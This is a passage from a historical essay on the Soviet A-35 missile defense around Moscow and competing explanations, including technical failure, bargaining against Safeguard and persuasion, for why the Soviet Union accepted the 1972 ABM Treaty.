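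The estimate's summary gives no kill probability, but the 0.6 used in the earlier worked example happens to fit. The first 45 interceptors destroy 27 objects and leave 18. Another 18 interceptors destroy about 11 of those. The defense has then used 63 of its 64 interceptors, and about seven objects still get through, which would be a catastrophe for a city if they were all warheads.

Decoys make this much worse. The 1972 estimate concluded that the A-35 could not tell them from warheads in space. The system also could not wait for the atmosphere to separate the decoys from the warheads, because it had no interceptor as fast as the American Sprint.

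This weakness came partly from an early choice. In 1962 the CIA obtained an article on missile defense from the top-secret edition of *Military Thought*, a Soviet military journal. The CIA's *Preliminary Comments on an Article from the TOP SECRET Version* (1962) observed that the Soviets seemed to prefer interception above 130,000 feet, possibly to protect the ground if the incoming warhead went off at full force. The CIA's reviewers thought this preference ignored the advantages of the atmosphere.

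A defender could hope to find a way to recognize decoys, but with MIRVs every object is a real warhead and the defender has to stop them all. According to a National Academies history of arms control, there was some doubt about whether decoys and other penetration aids would work, but none that a heavy MIRV attack would overwhelm the defenses of the time.

Once the A-35 is exhausted, it cannot stop any later missiles. If 45 objects are enough to exhaust it, an attacker needs 45 missiles with one warhead each, or 15 with three warheads each. If each of those three warheads also brings two convincing decoys, the attacker needs only five missiles.

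The A-35's radars were also vulnerable to blackout, a problem McNamara had raised about the American system. A high-altitude nuclear explosion strips electrons from the surrounding air, and the resulting charged region can absorb or bend radar waves. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the A-35's own interceptors would also have caused blackout. A successful interception might therefore have hidden the next warhead from the radars.

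There is some evidence against this. According to Air Power Australia, a website on military technology, the Soviet Union set off five nuclear explosions at altitudes of 80 to 300 kilometers to study blackout, and they did not impair System A. If this is right, blackout was a less certain weakness than decoys or MIRVs. But five separate tests are weak evidence of how a system would perform in a battle in which dozens of warheads might explode within minutes. The A-35 also had gaps in its radar coverage, so missiles from some directions might have arrived undetected.

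The defense may even have made Moscow less safe. *Analysis of Alternative ABM Limitations in SALT* (1970), an American paper written during the talks, notes that the United States had aimed additional weapons at the city because of it. This was a small example of the overreaction Wiesner had warned Johnson about, and its victims would have been the people the system was supposed to protect.

### The cuts around Moscow

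The Union of Concerned Scientists describes the original plan as eight complexes with 16 interceptors each, or 128 in all. American intelligence counted the same 128 launchers as 16 sites of eight. Construction slowed in 1968, and by 1969–70 there were four complexes with 64 interceptors in total. Ostapenko also gives a total of 64 for the final system but describes it as eight complexes of eight.

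The sources disagree more about when the system was finished. Ostapenko says the Defense Ministry did not complete construction until 1972. The military accepted three complexes in December 1971 and the whole system in December 1973, nine years after the first deadline. Americans may have counted launchers as complete once they could see them, long before the system passed its acceptance tests.

The Soviet Union cut back the Moscow ABM system in two stages, according to *Recent Developments in the Moscow ABM System* (1968), a CIA memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. In early 1964 builders abandoned the southeastern quarter of the ring, which left 12 sites. Work apparently stopped on four of those sometime in the year before June 1968.

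It is hard to believe that Americans persuaded the Soviet leadership to make the first cut, because McNamara, Foster and Ruina had begun making their case to Soviet officials and scientists only that January, weeks before construction stopped. The second cut came around the time of Glassboro or shortly afterward, so its timing fits either explanation.

In an August 1970 memorandum, which Burr published in heavily censored form, the CIA noted that the Soviets had considerably cut back their plans for Moscow's missile defense. The CIA thought they had probably done so because they realized that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the system.

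This is a sensible judgment, but the CIA had been less sure two years earlier. In the June 1968 memorandum, it said that even the full system could not have coped with a determined American attack, and suggested that the Soviets might only be pausing until they had something better against decoys and multiple warheads. If so, they might use arms talks to find out, without giving anything up, how serious Washington was about its new missiles. Satellite photographs could not show whether the Soviets were pausing or had lost faith in the system. They did not resume work on the missing sites before the treaty, which makes a loss of faith somewhat more likely.

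The 1972 estimate went further, saying that by signing the treaty the Soviet Union had "in effect" recognized that defense had fallen behind offense. This adds little, because it infers the Soviet motive from the signature that the motive is supposed to explain.

### What Soviet officials thought of the system

The Soviet evidence is better on this point, although much of it comes from men who were competing with each other for funding. HFUnderground's *A-35 Aldan*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, says that a review board raised many objections to the first A-35 design in the fall of 1962, and that the designers returned in 1964 with a nuclear-armed version. Ostapenko recalls events differently. He says the minister in charge of the radio industry told Fyodor Lukin, who headed a commission on missile defense, to get the A-35 condemned, and that Lukin refused and had to leave the ministry.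 These may be two accounts of the same review, and the board could have had honest objections even if the minister wanted the A-35 condemned.

Two larger projects competed with the A-35 for support. Taran, a proposal by the missile designer Vladimir Chelomei, would have used ICBMs as interceptors. Aurora was a plan to defend the whole country. Neither entered service. Ostapenko complains that Taran stopped the A-35's funding for two years and that Aurora, which he calls premature, took another year and a half from the program. He does not explain what the reviewers found wrong with either project.

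Podvig (2004), in *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг*, a dissertation on missile defense in relations between the two countries, argues that the programs Soviet officials paid for are a much better guide to what they believed than their public statements. When a project failed to get money, it was usually because officials thought its technology did not fit the prevailing ideas about security. By this standard, the Soviet government believed in defending Moscow but never had enough confidence in any design for defending the whole country. That supports the technical explanation, though a project can also lose its funding because its designer has lost his patron.

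Ostapenko's most useful testimony concerns the A-35. He admits that the 1959 requirements did not account for missiles with several warheads or for countermeasures against missile defense. When these appeared, most of the equipment already existed. Senior officials in the Defense Ministry and the radio ministry then began to ignore the A-35 and, he says, never found a solution. This testimony deserves considerable weight because Ostapenko would have preferred to say that the system was sound.

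The A-35's trial version, Aldan, failed in its first attempt against a warhead in early 1968 but passed the state trials in June 1970, two months before the CIA's memorandum. By then the system could do roughly what the ministry had asked for in 1959, but that was no longer much use against the United States.

Kisunko thought he could still save the system. He proposed new software to handle targets with many parts, and a second stage with three much more capable complexes. Argun, the test model for these complexes, was meant to track up to 100 objects and guide 24 interceptors at once. Around the end of 1971, the radio ministry stopped paying for Argun's computer and interceptors. With an older computer, Argun could track only 13 objects. Workers later blew up its finished launch positions.

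Ostapenko blames this on personal enemies. He says they used the ABM Treaty as a pretext, and that it did not forbid the second stage. He may be wrong about the treaty. If each of the three new complexes had 24 launchers, as Argun did, they would have brought the total around Moscow to 136, over the limit of 100. The treaty also allowed only 15 launchers at test ranges, so there may have been a legal reason for demolishing Argun's. But the money had apparently stopped several months before the treaty was signed.

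Petr Pleshakov, the Soviet delegate who had sharply questioned the American four-site proposal in 1971, was one of the officials who lost patience with the A-35. At the end of 1974, as the new minister, he proposed ending the work to modernize it. Kisunko wrote to Brezhnev, and a decree of June 1975 let the work continue with the easier goal of intercepting a single missile carrying several warheads or decoys. Having set this goal for its only missile defense, the Soviet government could not have expected much from the system in a large war.

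It is hard to say how much the cost of missile defense mattered. Soviet military budgets were secret, and Americans could only estimate what the same work would have cost in the United States. By that measure, Soviet development of missile defenses in the late 1960s took roughly half the effort of the American programs, a great deal for a much smaller economy. *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), an American intelligence estimate published by the Office of the Historian, predicted growing competition for resources between civilian and military programs and within the armed forces. A disappointing system is easier to cut when the rocket forces want the same money, but such competition does not show that leaders would have abandoned a system that worked.

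### Why sign a treaty?

Technical difficulties explain fairly well why the Soviet Union slowed and stopped building missile defenses, but they explain less well why it agreed to the treaty. A government that cannot build something today can wait and try again later without promising its rival that it won't.

The Soviet Union was also still developing ABM systems, and the 1972 estimate described two new ones at its test range. One could have had its first sites ready about a year after construction began, but it would have worked only against fairly simple warheads, such as those on the Polaris submarine missile or those China might build. Soviet engineers were still looking for a better system, and the treaty would stop them from deploying one nationwide.

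The Soviets arguably gave up little by signing the treaty, but that does not explain what they hoped to gain. They could continue research and keep Moscow's defenses, which still had some value against a weak attacker. *Soviet ABM Developments*, a 1969 Pentagon paper by Packard, argued that the pattern of Soviet radar construction pointed to growing concern about Chinese missiles. Kissinger's office expected critics of the treaty to complain that the Soviets would also get some protection against Britain and France. But the Soviets negotiated over the treaty for two and a half years, and Shchukin himself proposed that it rule out a defense of the national territory, so they presumably wanted something from it.

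The usual reply is that a treaty would also stop a richer rival from succeeding. But Soviet engineers had little reason to fear an American system if they thought nobody could make missile defense work. The reply is more convincing if they doubted only their own ability to do it, since the Americans had more money and the fast interceptor that the A-35 lacked. In that case, equal limits would have hurt the United States more, because it was giving up the better chance of success.

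Even a Soviet planner who expected the American system to fail might have wanted the treaty, because he could not be certain it would fail. He would probably have asked for more warheads, much as the United States had responded to a Moscow system that turned out to be rather poor. A treaty would have spared the Soviet Union the cost of those warheads.

Officials who had lost faith in missile defense may also have had a domestic reason to welcome a treaty, because it made it harder for designers to reopen the question. Kisunko kept finding new ways to continue, and even in 1975 an appeal to Brezhnev won him a partial reprieve. Ostapenko's complaint about his enemies fits this explanation, although he offers it as evidence of a crime against the state.

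## The view that Moscow struck a bargain to stop the American program

The American ABM program would explain what Soviet leaders hoped to gain from a treaty. At Glassboro, McNamara had asked Kosygin to limit ABMs when only the Soviet Union was deploying them. By the time SALT opened in November 1969, the United States had a better-funded and more advanced program. The Soviet Union had also caught up in ICBMs, so it could accept limits without making itself permanently inferior.

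On this view, Soviet leaders gave up a nationwide missile defense they were nowhere near having in exchange for stopping one the Americans might have built. This bargain would not have required them to change their minds about whether defense was moral.

### McNamara announces a system he opposed

McNamara announced Sentinel, a light antimissile system, to newspaper editors in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, after arguing at length against missile defense. According to his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, 400 of which could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Sentinel would cost $5 billion. A summary published with the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) notes that he still considered an agreement with Moscow just as urgent.

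The contradiction came from domestic politics. According to a State Department history, McNamara had told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, and the Joint Chiefs also wanted one. With a light system to defend against China, Johnson could partly satisfy them without openly challenging the Soviet Union.

But Soviet leaders had good reason to think that Sentinel concerned them too. In August, Rostow had pointed out that the system could also protect Minuteman missiles against a Soviet attack (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967). McNamara warned in San Francisco that "pressures will develop to expand it into a heavy Soviet-oriented ABM system" (quoted in the newspaper editorial *The Wrong Race*, 1967). He probably meant this as advice to Congress, but officials in Moscow could take it as a prediction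 that the system would be expanded against them.

Some Americans already saw the system as something to trade. In Time's *The Missing Card*, an expert at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, called the decision more diplomatic than defensive. He said a great power needed cards to play, and that the United States had been missing this one. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opposed a heavy system but hoped a light one might lead to negotiations.

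Nixon later claimed that the American program had helped bring Moscow to negotiate. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), he said that the Soviet Union had opened the way to arms talks four days after the United States went forward with Sentinel in 1968. The timing fits Moscow's more positive reply of June 1968. But that reply also came shortly before the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Dobrynin had asked about a package in March 1966, a year and a half before McNamara announced Sentinel. The American program may have hurried Soviet leaders, but it did not give them the idea of negotiating.

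### Safeguard and the tied vote

By early 1969 many Americans were objecting to Sentinel. Nixon ordered a review, and on March 14 he announced that he would replace it with Safeguard, which would use much the same equipment. He moved the sites away from the big cities and gave priority to defending Minuteman silos. He explained that even a heavy defense of cities would still leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead, and that building one might look like preparation for a first strike. A defense of missiles could be well short of perfect and still save enough of them to deter an attack.

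Safeguard was still a large program. The full plan had 12 sites, and its second phase would have given the whole country some protection against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Nixon said he would review the plan every year in light of the threat, the technology and any arms talks. He could therefore slow the program if Moscow negotiated and speed it up if not.

When asked whether the Soviets would see Safeguard as an escalation, Nixon said they would not, because they had always thought in defensive terms. This is hard to reconcile with using the program as a bargaining chip, since the Soviets would make concessions to stop Safeguard only if it worried them. But Nixon was trying to win over a skeptical Senate and may not have believed his own answer.

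*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, describes how he and former Secretary of State Dean Acheson lobbied members of Congress for Safeguard through a group called the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy. Opponents included eminent scientists, among them former White House science advisers, who doubted that such a complex system would work and feared that it would speed up the arms race. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor.

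### A program to trade

Burr explains that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to trade limits on Safeguard for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. *America's Cold Warrior* goes further, calling this leverage the program's primary purpose. But Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted the system for its own sake. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that they expected American advantages in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing to produce a defense far better than anything the Soviets could build. Many defense officials saw Safeguard as only the first step.

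The private assessments of Safeguard were much worse. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr 2000), a second collection of declassified documents, includes several assessments that reached Kissinger in early 1970. A panel of presidential science advisers reported that Safeguard would make little difference to the survival of Minuteman. Laurence Lynn, Kissinger's assistant for program analysis, supported the program but warned that critics could accuse the White House of "proceeding with a virtually worthless system." In April he was surprised to learn that Bell Laboratories, the chief contractor, also had deep doubts, partly because the radars could not tell warheads from decoys. Nixon guessed that the company was really worried about its scientists and its public image.

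Kissinger wanted to keep spending on Safeguard anyway, in part to strengthen the American position in the talks. This makes some sense, because a system can be a useful bargaining chip as long as the other side thinks that it might work or that something better will follow. But Smith wanted to limit the next phase to research and development, so that the United States would not commit itself to a system it might soon agree to give up in the negotiations.

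Semenov's statements at SALT are the best evidence that the bargaining chip had some value. On November 28, 1969, he told the Americans that a country facing even a thin area defense could fear that it would "evolve into a system facilitating a first strike." In July 1971 he objected to the Minuteman sites as the "nucleus of an area defense system," because they could protect other targets deep inside the United States. He seems to have worried less about Safeguard as it stood than about what it could become, and Laird and Packard liked it for that same potential.

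Although negotiators do not always mean what they say, Semenov had some reason to hide a fear of the American program rather than invent one. Admitting it would have let the United States demand more in return for giving the program up.

The worry was also reasonable. In a May 1969 memorandum, Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest," because it would increase the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the size of that retaliation might affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Soviet leaders presumably did not see the memorandum, but it described the advantage they would have wanted to deny the United States.

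Nixon tried to use the Soviets' concern. He thought his March 1971 proposal to allow four American sites and one Soviet site might influence Moscow by suggesting that Washington meant to turn Safeguard into an area defense.

Soviet leaders may even have considered giving up the Moscow system to stop Safeguard entirely. In July 1971 Smith informally raised the idea of a complete ban, and Semenov's delegation was plainly interested. Nixon ordered Smith to drop the idea on August 12, so nobody found out how serious the interest was. Kissinger apparently doubted it because Dobrynin had never mentioned a ban in their private talks. The Soviet delegation had also said in May that the permitted level of missile defense could not be zero, and its formal proposal was still to defend only the capitals.

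### Parity and the package

Kosygin had insisted on limiting offensive and defensive weapons together. In 1967 this was difficult because the simplest limit on offensive weapons was a freeze, which would have kept the Soviet Union behind. Nixon said in March 1969 that the talks under discussion involved "only freezing where we are," so the timing of the freeze mattered a great deal.

The table below shows why. The Soviet figures are rounded Western estimates for about the middle of each year. Other estimates differ by a hundred or more, depending on the month and how they count silos under construction.

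| Year | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,054 | 500–700 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 800–900 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,000–1,100 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | about 1,300 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | about 1,500 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,500 |

The American force stayed at 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan missiles throughout. If both countries had stopped building in 1967, the Soviet Union would have had roughly half to two-thirds as many ICBMs as the United States. To reach equality, the Americans would have had to scrap hundreds of missiles or build no more while the Soviets caught up. A freeze in 1969 would have left the two countries roughly equal. After that, a freeze would have favored the Soviet Union, at least in ICBMs.

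Parity in ICBMs did not mean overall parity, since in 1967 the United States also had 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Time's *The ABM*, part of a 1969 article on the missile defense debate, judged that the United States was still ahead in its overall ability to deliver nuclear weapons, although the Soviets had tripled their land-based missiles in little more than two years. But that March, Nixon wrote on a memorandum that the Soviets had "closed the gap." If Nixon believed this, Soviet leaders could expect him to bargain with them more or less as equals.

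Parity also changed what the Soviet Union could gain from limits on defense. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and that an American defense could destroy 300 of them but a Soviet one only 50. If each country fires all its warheads at the other, 700 reach the United States and 950 reach the Soviet Union. Now suppose that a treaty limits each side to a defense that can destroy 50. The Soviet Union is no safer, but without building any more warheads, it could land 250 more on the United States.

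By 1970, unlike in 1967, the Soviet Union had more to gain than to lose from limits on missile defenses alone, if its leaders expected the American system to work much better than their own A-35. Those who knew about the A-35's weaknesses had reason to expect this.

Parity helps explain why Moscow acted when it did, but it mainly made an agreement acceptable. It did not give Soviet leaders a reason to limit missile defenses if they had no American program to fear.

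### China, money and better relations

Chinese missiles gave both governments a reason to keep some defense. Nixon said in March 1969 that the Soviet radars around Moscow now faced China as well as the United States, and that neither country would want to be "naked" against a Chinese threat. Smith made the same point about the Moscow system to Nixon in June 1971. Nitze, who represented the Defense Department on Smith's delegation, replied that the system mainly protected the Soviet High Command. His biographer finds no solid evidence for or against Nitze's claim.

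China may therefore explain why the Soviets kept one ABM system, but it does not explain why they gave up the option of building others. A government worried mainly about Chinese missiles would have asked for a light defense of the whole country, as Nixon expected Moscow to do. Soviet leaders may also have wanted better relations with Washington to avoid facing two hostile powers at once, but they could have improved relations without an ABM treaty.

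The case that Moscow wanted to save money is somewhat better. *Time* reported in 1969 that Soviet military spending roughly equaled American spending outside Vietnam, although the Soviet economy was only about half as large. The magazine also cited reports, without giving their source, of a Soviet plan to spend $25 billion on more than 5,000 Galosh interceptors. If the plan existed, the treaty limit of 200 saved Moscow a great deal of money. Kosygin had complained at Glassboro about requests for money that he could not meet, and matching a large American ABM program would have led to more of them.

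The Soviet government continued to build missiles and submarines at great expense during the talks, so it did not accept the treaty simply because it was financially exhausted. More likely, its leaders had better uses for the money than an ABM race against a richer country.

Brezhnev's interest in better relations is harder to assess. He went ahead with the Moscow summit less than three weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, so he must have valued it highly. But this is evidence about May 1972, and the Soviets had accepted the idea of capital-only defense two years earlier, when relations were cooler and nobody had arranged a summit.

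### Whether Moscow could have waited

The main objection to this view is that Congress was already stopping the program without any Soviet concessions. By the fall of 1969, according to Maurer, Laird and Packard no longer expected to get all 12 sites in the near future. In January 1971 Kissinger's staff warned that the administration might lose Safeguard to Congress altogether. Congress later shut down the North Dakota site against the wishes of the Ford administration. Burr calls this the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons program on its own.

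A patient Soviet government might therefore have refused to negotiate and watched the American program fail. It would then have kept the right to build a nationwide defense if its engineers ever found a good design.

Defenders of the bargaining view can reply that Soviet leaders could not have known this in 1970. Congress had just approved two sites, and the Pentagon wanted a third at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, according to *HAK FY71 Safeguard Decision JAN 1970* (1970), a paper prepared for Nixon. That summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended only missile fields. Laird and Packard became optimistic again and soon regretted the offer of capital-only defense. By late 1971 the Defense Department was proposing to place short-range interceptors beside the missile silos, with thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars in all.

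Opinion in Congress had also changed quickly before. A September 1967 newspaper report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, described the reaction to Sentinel in Congress as generally favorable. Less than two years later the Senate was evenly split. Nitze blamed much of the opposition on disillusionment with the Vietnam War, and if he was right, support for missile defense might have recovered once the war ended. Pentagon leaders had trouble predicting what Congress would do, and the Politburo is unlikely to have done much better.

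Some evidence supports the other side. *America's Cold Warrior* describes Soviet leaders as able to "read US politics clearly" and adjust their tactics accordingly. This seems to reflect Nitze's view that the Soviets were outmaneuvering his own government. But the Senate had debated Safeguard publicly, and Andropov's memorandum of April 1971 shows that the KGB knew how much trouble Nixon had had with Congress. The Soviets probably knew that Safeguard was in danger, but not whether it would survive.

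In that situation a treaty was still worth having. Congress could refuse money one year and grant it the next, whereas the treaty had no end date and also committed future presidents. The Soviets gave up little by signing, because they could keep the system around Moscow. Even if they thought a large American defense was unlikely, they could reasonably accept those limits to guard against it.

The uncertainty over Safeguard also strengthened the Soviet position in the talks. Nixon needed an agreement before Congress ended the program, which was his bargaining chip, and Nitze worried that without it Moscow would have no reason to reduce its largest missiles. The American program's weakness may have had less effect on the Soviets' decision to sign than on how much they had to concede.

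### Advantage and stability in Washington

Maurer's account helps explain why Washington was willing to make this bargain. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control. Supporters of disarmament want to reduce weapons and weaken the interests that promote them. Others seek stability by limiting the weapons that most tempt a country to strike first. Still others seek advantage by restraining a dangerous rival more than their own country. Governments often pursue several of these purposes at once, because officials can support the same agreement for different reasons.

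In late 1969, senior Nixon administration officials favored low limits on missile defense for different reasons. Smith and Secretary of State Rogers thought ABM systems were destabilizing. Laird and Packard came to want low limits because Congress would not pay for many American sites, and a treaty could hold the Soviets to the same level. Kissinger combined both aims. He had told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best."

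The final treaty gave Smith's side strict limits with no end date, while Laird's side got a working ABM site, continued testing, and research on new technologies. Laird's side also got the right to withdraw, which the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary. Laird and Packard hoped the treaty would hold back the Soviets while American technology improved and the political mood changed.

Maurer sometimes describes the treaty as serving all three purposes, but he notes that the American government did not seriously consider the third, disarmament, as a reason for it in the early 1970s. By the 1980s, advocates of disarmament had embraced the treaty because they thought limits on defense would make deep cuts in offensive weapons possible. This later purpose helps explain why the treaty lasted.

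Other historians have also come to see arms control as more competitive. Cameron notes in *Negotiating Primacy*, an article mainly about the arms talks of the 1980s, that recent scholars see American policy at SALT as an attempt to limit Soviet strengths while protecting American ones. Maurer thinks Soviet leaders may have sought an advantage too, but he describes the evidence about their motives as limited and mixed.

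In his account, the bargain looks less like a trade of two working programs. Laird accepted limits partly because he expected to lose most of Safeguard anyway, and the Soviets accepted them when they had no good design for a nationwide defense. Each government gave up something it probably could not have had soon and worried that the other might get it first. The United States kept the right to withdraw from the treaty, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush's administration announced that it would do so. By then, if Soviet leaders had wanted to stop an American missile defense, they had delayed a nationwide one by almost thirty years.

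## Whether Soviet beliefs changed: the tests that separate the views

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, thought Soviet leaders had never accepted McNamara's reasoning. In July 1977 he published an essay in *Commentary* titled "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War." If he was right, the Soviet Union kept its old beliefs and signed the ABM Treaty for other reasons, so the treaty is not a case of successful persuasion.

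### Pipes and Garthoff

Pipes explained his view in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (1986). In 1976 he had served on Team B, a panel that reviewed the evidence on the Soviet military threat for the director of the CIA. He thought the CIA's analysts were "mirror imaging," assuming that Soviet planners, like Americans, saw no use for more weapons once they had enough to retaliate. But the Soviet Union had reached parity in 1969 and kept building, notably the SS-18, a very large ICBM with ten warheads. It also hardened its silos, built shelters for its leaders, planned evacuations and kept the only working ABM system in the world. Pipes concluded that the Soviet Union meant to destroy most American missiles if war came and to survive retaliation with whatever weapons the Americans had left.

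He told a dinner audience that the Soviets would be ahead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982, according to *U.S. Defense* (Gadecki, 1977), a report in Harvard's student newspaper.

Pipes regarded Soviet arms control as "pure tactics" and called the ABM Treaty a classic example. In his account, the Soviets refused to limit missile defenses until Congress narrowly voted to fund an American system, then agreed immediately because they realized American technology was better.

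A Hoover Institution book note argues that after Glassboro the Soviet Union went to great lengths to convince Americans that it thought about nuclear weapons the way they did. Meanwhile, according to the note, the Soviet military explained its own thinking in professional literature that was mostly classified and that few American researchers could or would read. If so, Semenov's remarks at SALT about destabilizing defenses are almost no evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

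Raymond Garthoff, who helped negotiate the treaty's final terms as a member of the American delegation, argued in a 1978 article that mutual deterrence had become part of Soviet policy. According to a summary in The New York Review of Books, he and George Kennan, a former American ambassador in Moscow, held that the belligerent Soviet statements were largely domestic propaganda and that Soviet leaders knew a nuclear war would be catastrophic for both countries. Both Garthoff and Pipes had a stake in the dispute. Garthoff was defending the assumptions behind a treaty he had helped negotiate, and Pipes was campaigning against SALT II, the next agreement on offensive weapons.

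Better evidence came from interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, held with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Burr and Savranskaya published the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). In 1968 a Soviet Defense Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. According to the interviews, no one in the leadership believed the official ideological claim that the country could survive one. At a 1972 exercise, officers told the leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button and asked whether this was definitely an exercise.

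Burr and Savranskaya conclude that the interviews do not support Pipes, which seems right about Soviet beliefs on the outcome of a nuclear war. The evidence also partly answers the Hoover Institution's objection, because neither the study nor the exercise was staged for Americans. But the people describing them were talking to an American contractor many years later, and may have remembered Brezhnev as more frightened than he was.

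The interviews suggest another explanation for the buildup that impressed Pipes. The Soviet weapons industry delivered more missiles than the armed forces had asked for, and its officials resisted cuts because the cuts would cause unemployment. A large arsenal could therefore reflect the industry's political power rather than a plan to win a war. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded.

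The interviews do not vindicate McNamara either. The Soviets had wanted more ICBMs than the United States, and nearly everyone interviewed thought the Americans were preparing a first strike. In the 1960s Defense Minister Andrei Grechko and other military leaders sought the means to strike first if they saw an attack coming. Kosygin opposed this so strongly that he forbade any discussion of it. So although he rejected McNamara's argument at Glassboro, he did not believe in the doctrine Pipes described. He seems to have wanted to defend Soviet cities without planning to attack first, much as he told the British.

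To some extent Pipes and Garthoff were arguing about different beliefs. A leader can think that nuclear war would ruin his country, and want enough missiles to deter one, without thinking it wise to leave his own cities undefended. McNamara needed Kosygin to accept that leaving them undefended was wise. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* describes a Soviet doctrine that combined deterrence with an effort to survive and defeat the main enemy if deterrence failed, an effort that was also supposed to help prevent war. Someone who held this doctrine accepted deterrence, as Garthoff said, but not the American idea that both sides should stay vulnerable.

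One detail in the interviews does support the case for persuasion. Brezhnev came to rely heavily on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, for advice on strategic policy, and Keldysh opposed large investments in ABM systems. He may well be the academy president who, in Rani's account, urged the leadership to concentrate on deterrence. Keldysh could therefore have carried the Pugwash scientists' views to the leaders, a step for which Rani had found little evidence. But Burr and Savranskaya do not report why he opposed the investments. He may have thought that defenses would provoke the Americans, or that they would not work.

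### What each explanation predicts

Since the testimony does not settle the matter, it helps to ask what the Soviet government should have done if each explanation were true.

| Explanation | Slowdown and talks | Soviet demands, 1966–72 | Conduct after 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Follow the American arguments | Change as leaders accept the arguments | Restraint even when Soviet engineers have something to build |
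| Technical failure | Follow bad results or better American warheads | Need not change much | New construction if the technology improves |
| Bargain | Follow the American program | Change with the balance of weapons | Compliance while the Americans comply, with research as insurance |
| No change of belief | Follow whatever is useful at the time | Stay the same beneath new language | Evasion where Moscow can get away with it |

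The last two rows overlap because a government can make and keep a bargain without changing its beliefs. Pipes himself explained the treaty as a bargain.

### Timing

The Soviet Union cut the A-35 a second time sometime in the year before June 1968. Moscow did not agree to talks until that summer, so the slowdown was not a concession made in negotiations. The second cut also came more than three years after American scientists and officials had begun to argue against missile defense.

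It is less clear whether the American program came before the Soviet halt. McNamara announced Sentinel in September 1967, and work at the Soviet sites could have stopped a little before that or well after it. Moscow would also have decided to stop some time before the halt was visible in satellite images. If it decided in the summer of 1967, neither Sentinel nor the Doty group's meeting in Moscow that December can explain the decision. Neither can explain the first cut, in early 1964, because it preceded both.

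Work on a successor to the A-35 makes the slowdown look less like a renunciation. According to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, a page on a private website about Cold War military sites, work on this system, the A-135, began in late 1968. By late 1969 its designers had chosen two layers of interceptors, much like the American Spartan and Sprint. The CIA had guessed in 1968 that the Soviets might only be pausing until they had something better, and these dates suggest that the agency was at least partly right. Soviet officials had lost confidence in the A-35, but some still wanted to defend Moscow and were willing to pay for another attempt.

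Pipes's chronology is weak, because the Soviets had agreed to talks a year before the Senate approved Safeguard's first two sites. His claim fits the low limits better, since Moscow showed interest in capital-only defense eight months after the vote. But Washington had not offered a capital-only limit earlier, so nobody knows how Moscow would have responded to one in 1968.

The technical explanation best fits the timing of the construction around Moscow. It fits the timing of the decision to negotiate less well, because the Soviets were already considering negotiations in 1966, while they were still building.

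### Consistency

Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation at later talks on strategic arms, writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that "in the long run, American reasons reached Soviet leaders." He says the result was a compromise to negotiate about both defensive and offensive weapons.

The Soviet diplomat's testimony is useful, but the compromise he describes was the package Moscow had proposed in 1966. It was mostly the Americans who had changed their position on the scope of the negotiations.

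The Soviet demand did change later, when Moscow pressed for an agreement on ABM systems alone. Nazarkin quotes Timerbaev's recollection that at the start of SALT the United States mainly wanted to limit missile defenses and the Soviet Union mainly wanted to limit offensive weapons. That describes 1967 fairly well, but by 1971 the two positions had nearly reversed. The Soviets had by then overtaken the Americans in ICBMs, which is a simpler explanation for the change than a new belief that defenses were the root of the arms race, though such a belief could also have led Moscow to ask for an ABM treaty first.

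The Soviets changed most in how much missile defense they were willing to give up and how they talked about it. Kosygin praised missile defense in London, but less than three years later Semenov was warning about it at SALT, and in 1970 Moscow accepted limiting it to national capitals.

Skeptics could plausibly argue that Soviet diplomats had only learned better arguments for what their government already wanted, but this assumes that the government had a single opinion. Novikov and Shchukin had held opposite views of missile defense in the mid-1960s, and the leaders were still undecided in 1967. The people who doubted missile defense may have prevailed within the government between 1967 and 1970 without changing many minds. They could have used American reasoning, the A-35's failures and the Safeguard program together, which would make it rather artificial to ask which one persuaded the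 government.

### What the Soviet Union built under the treaty

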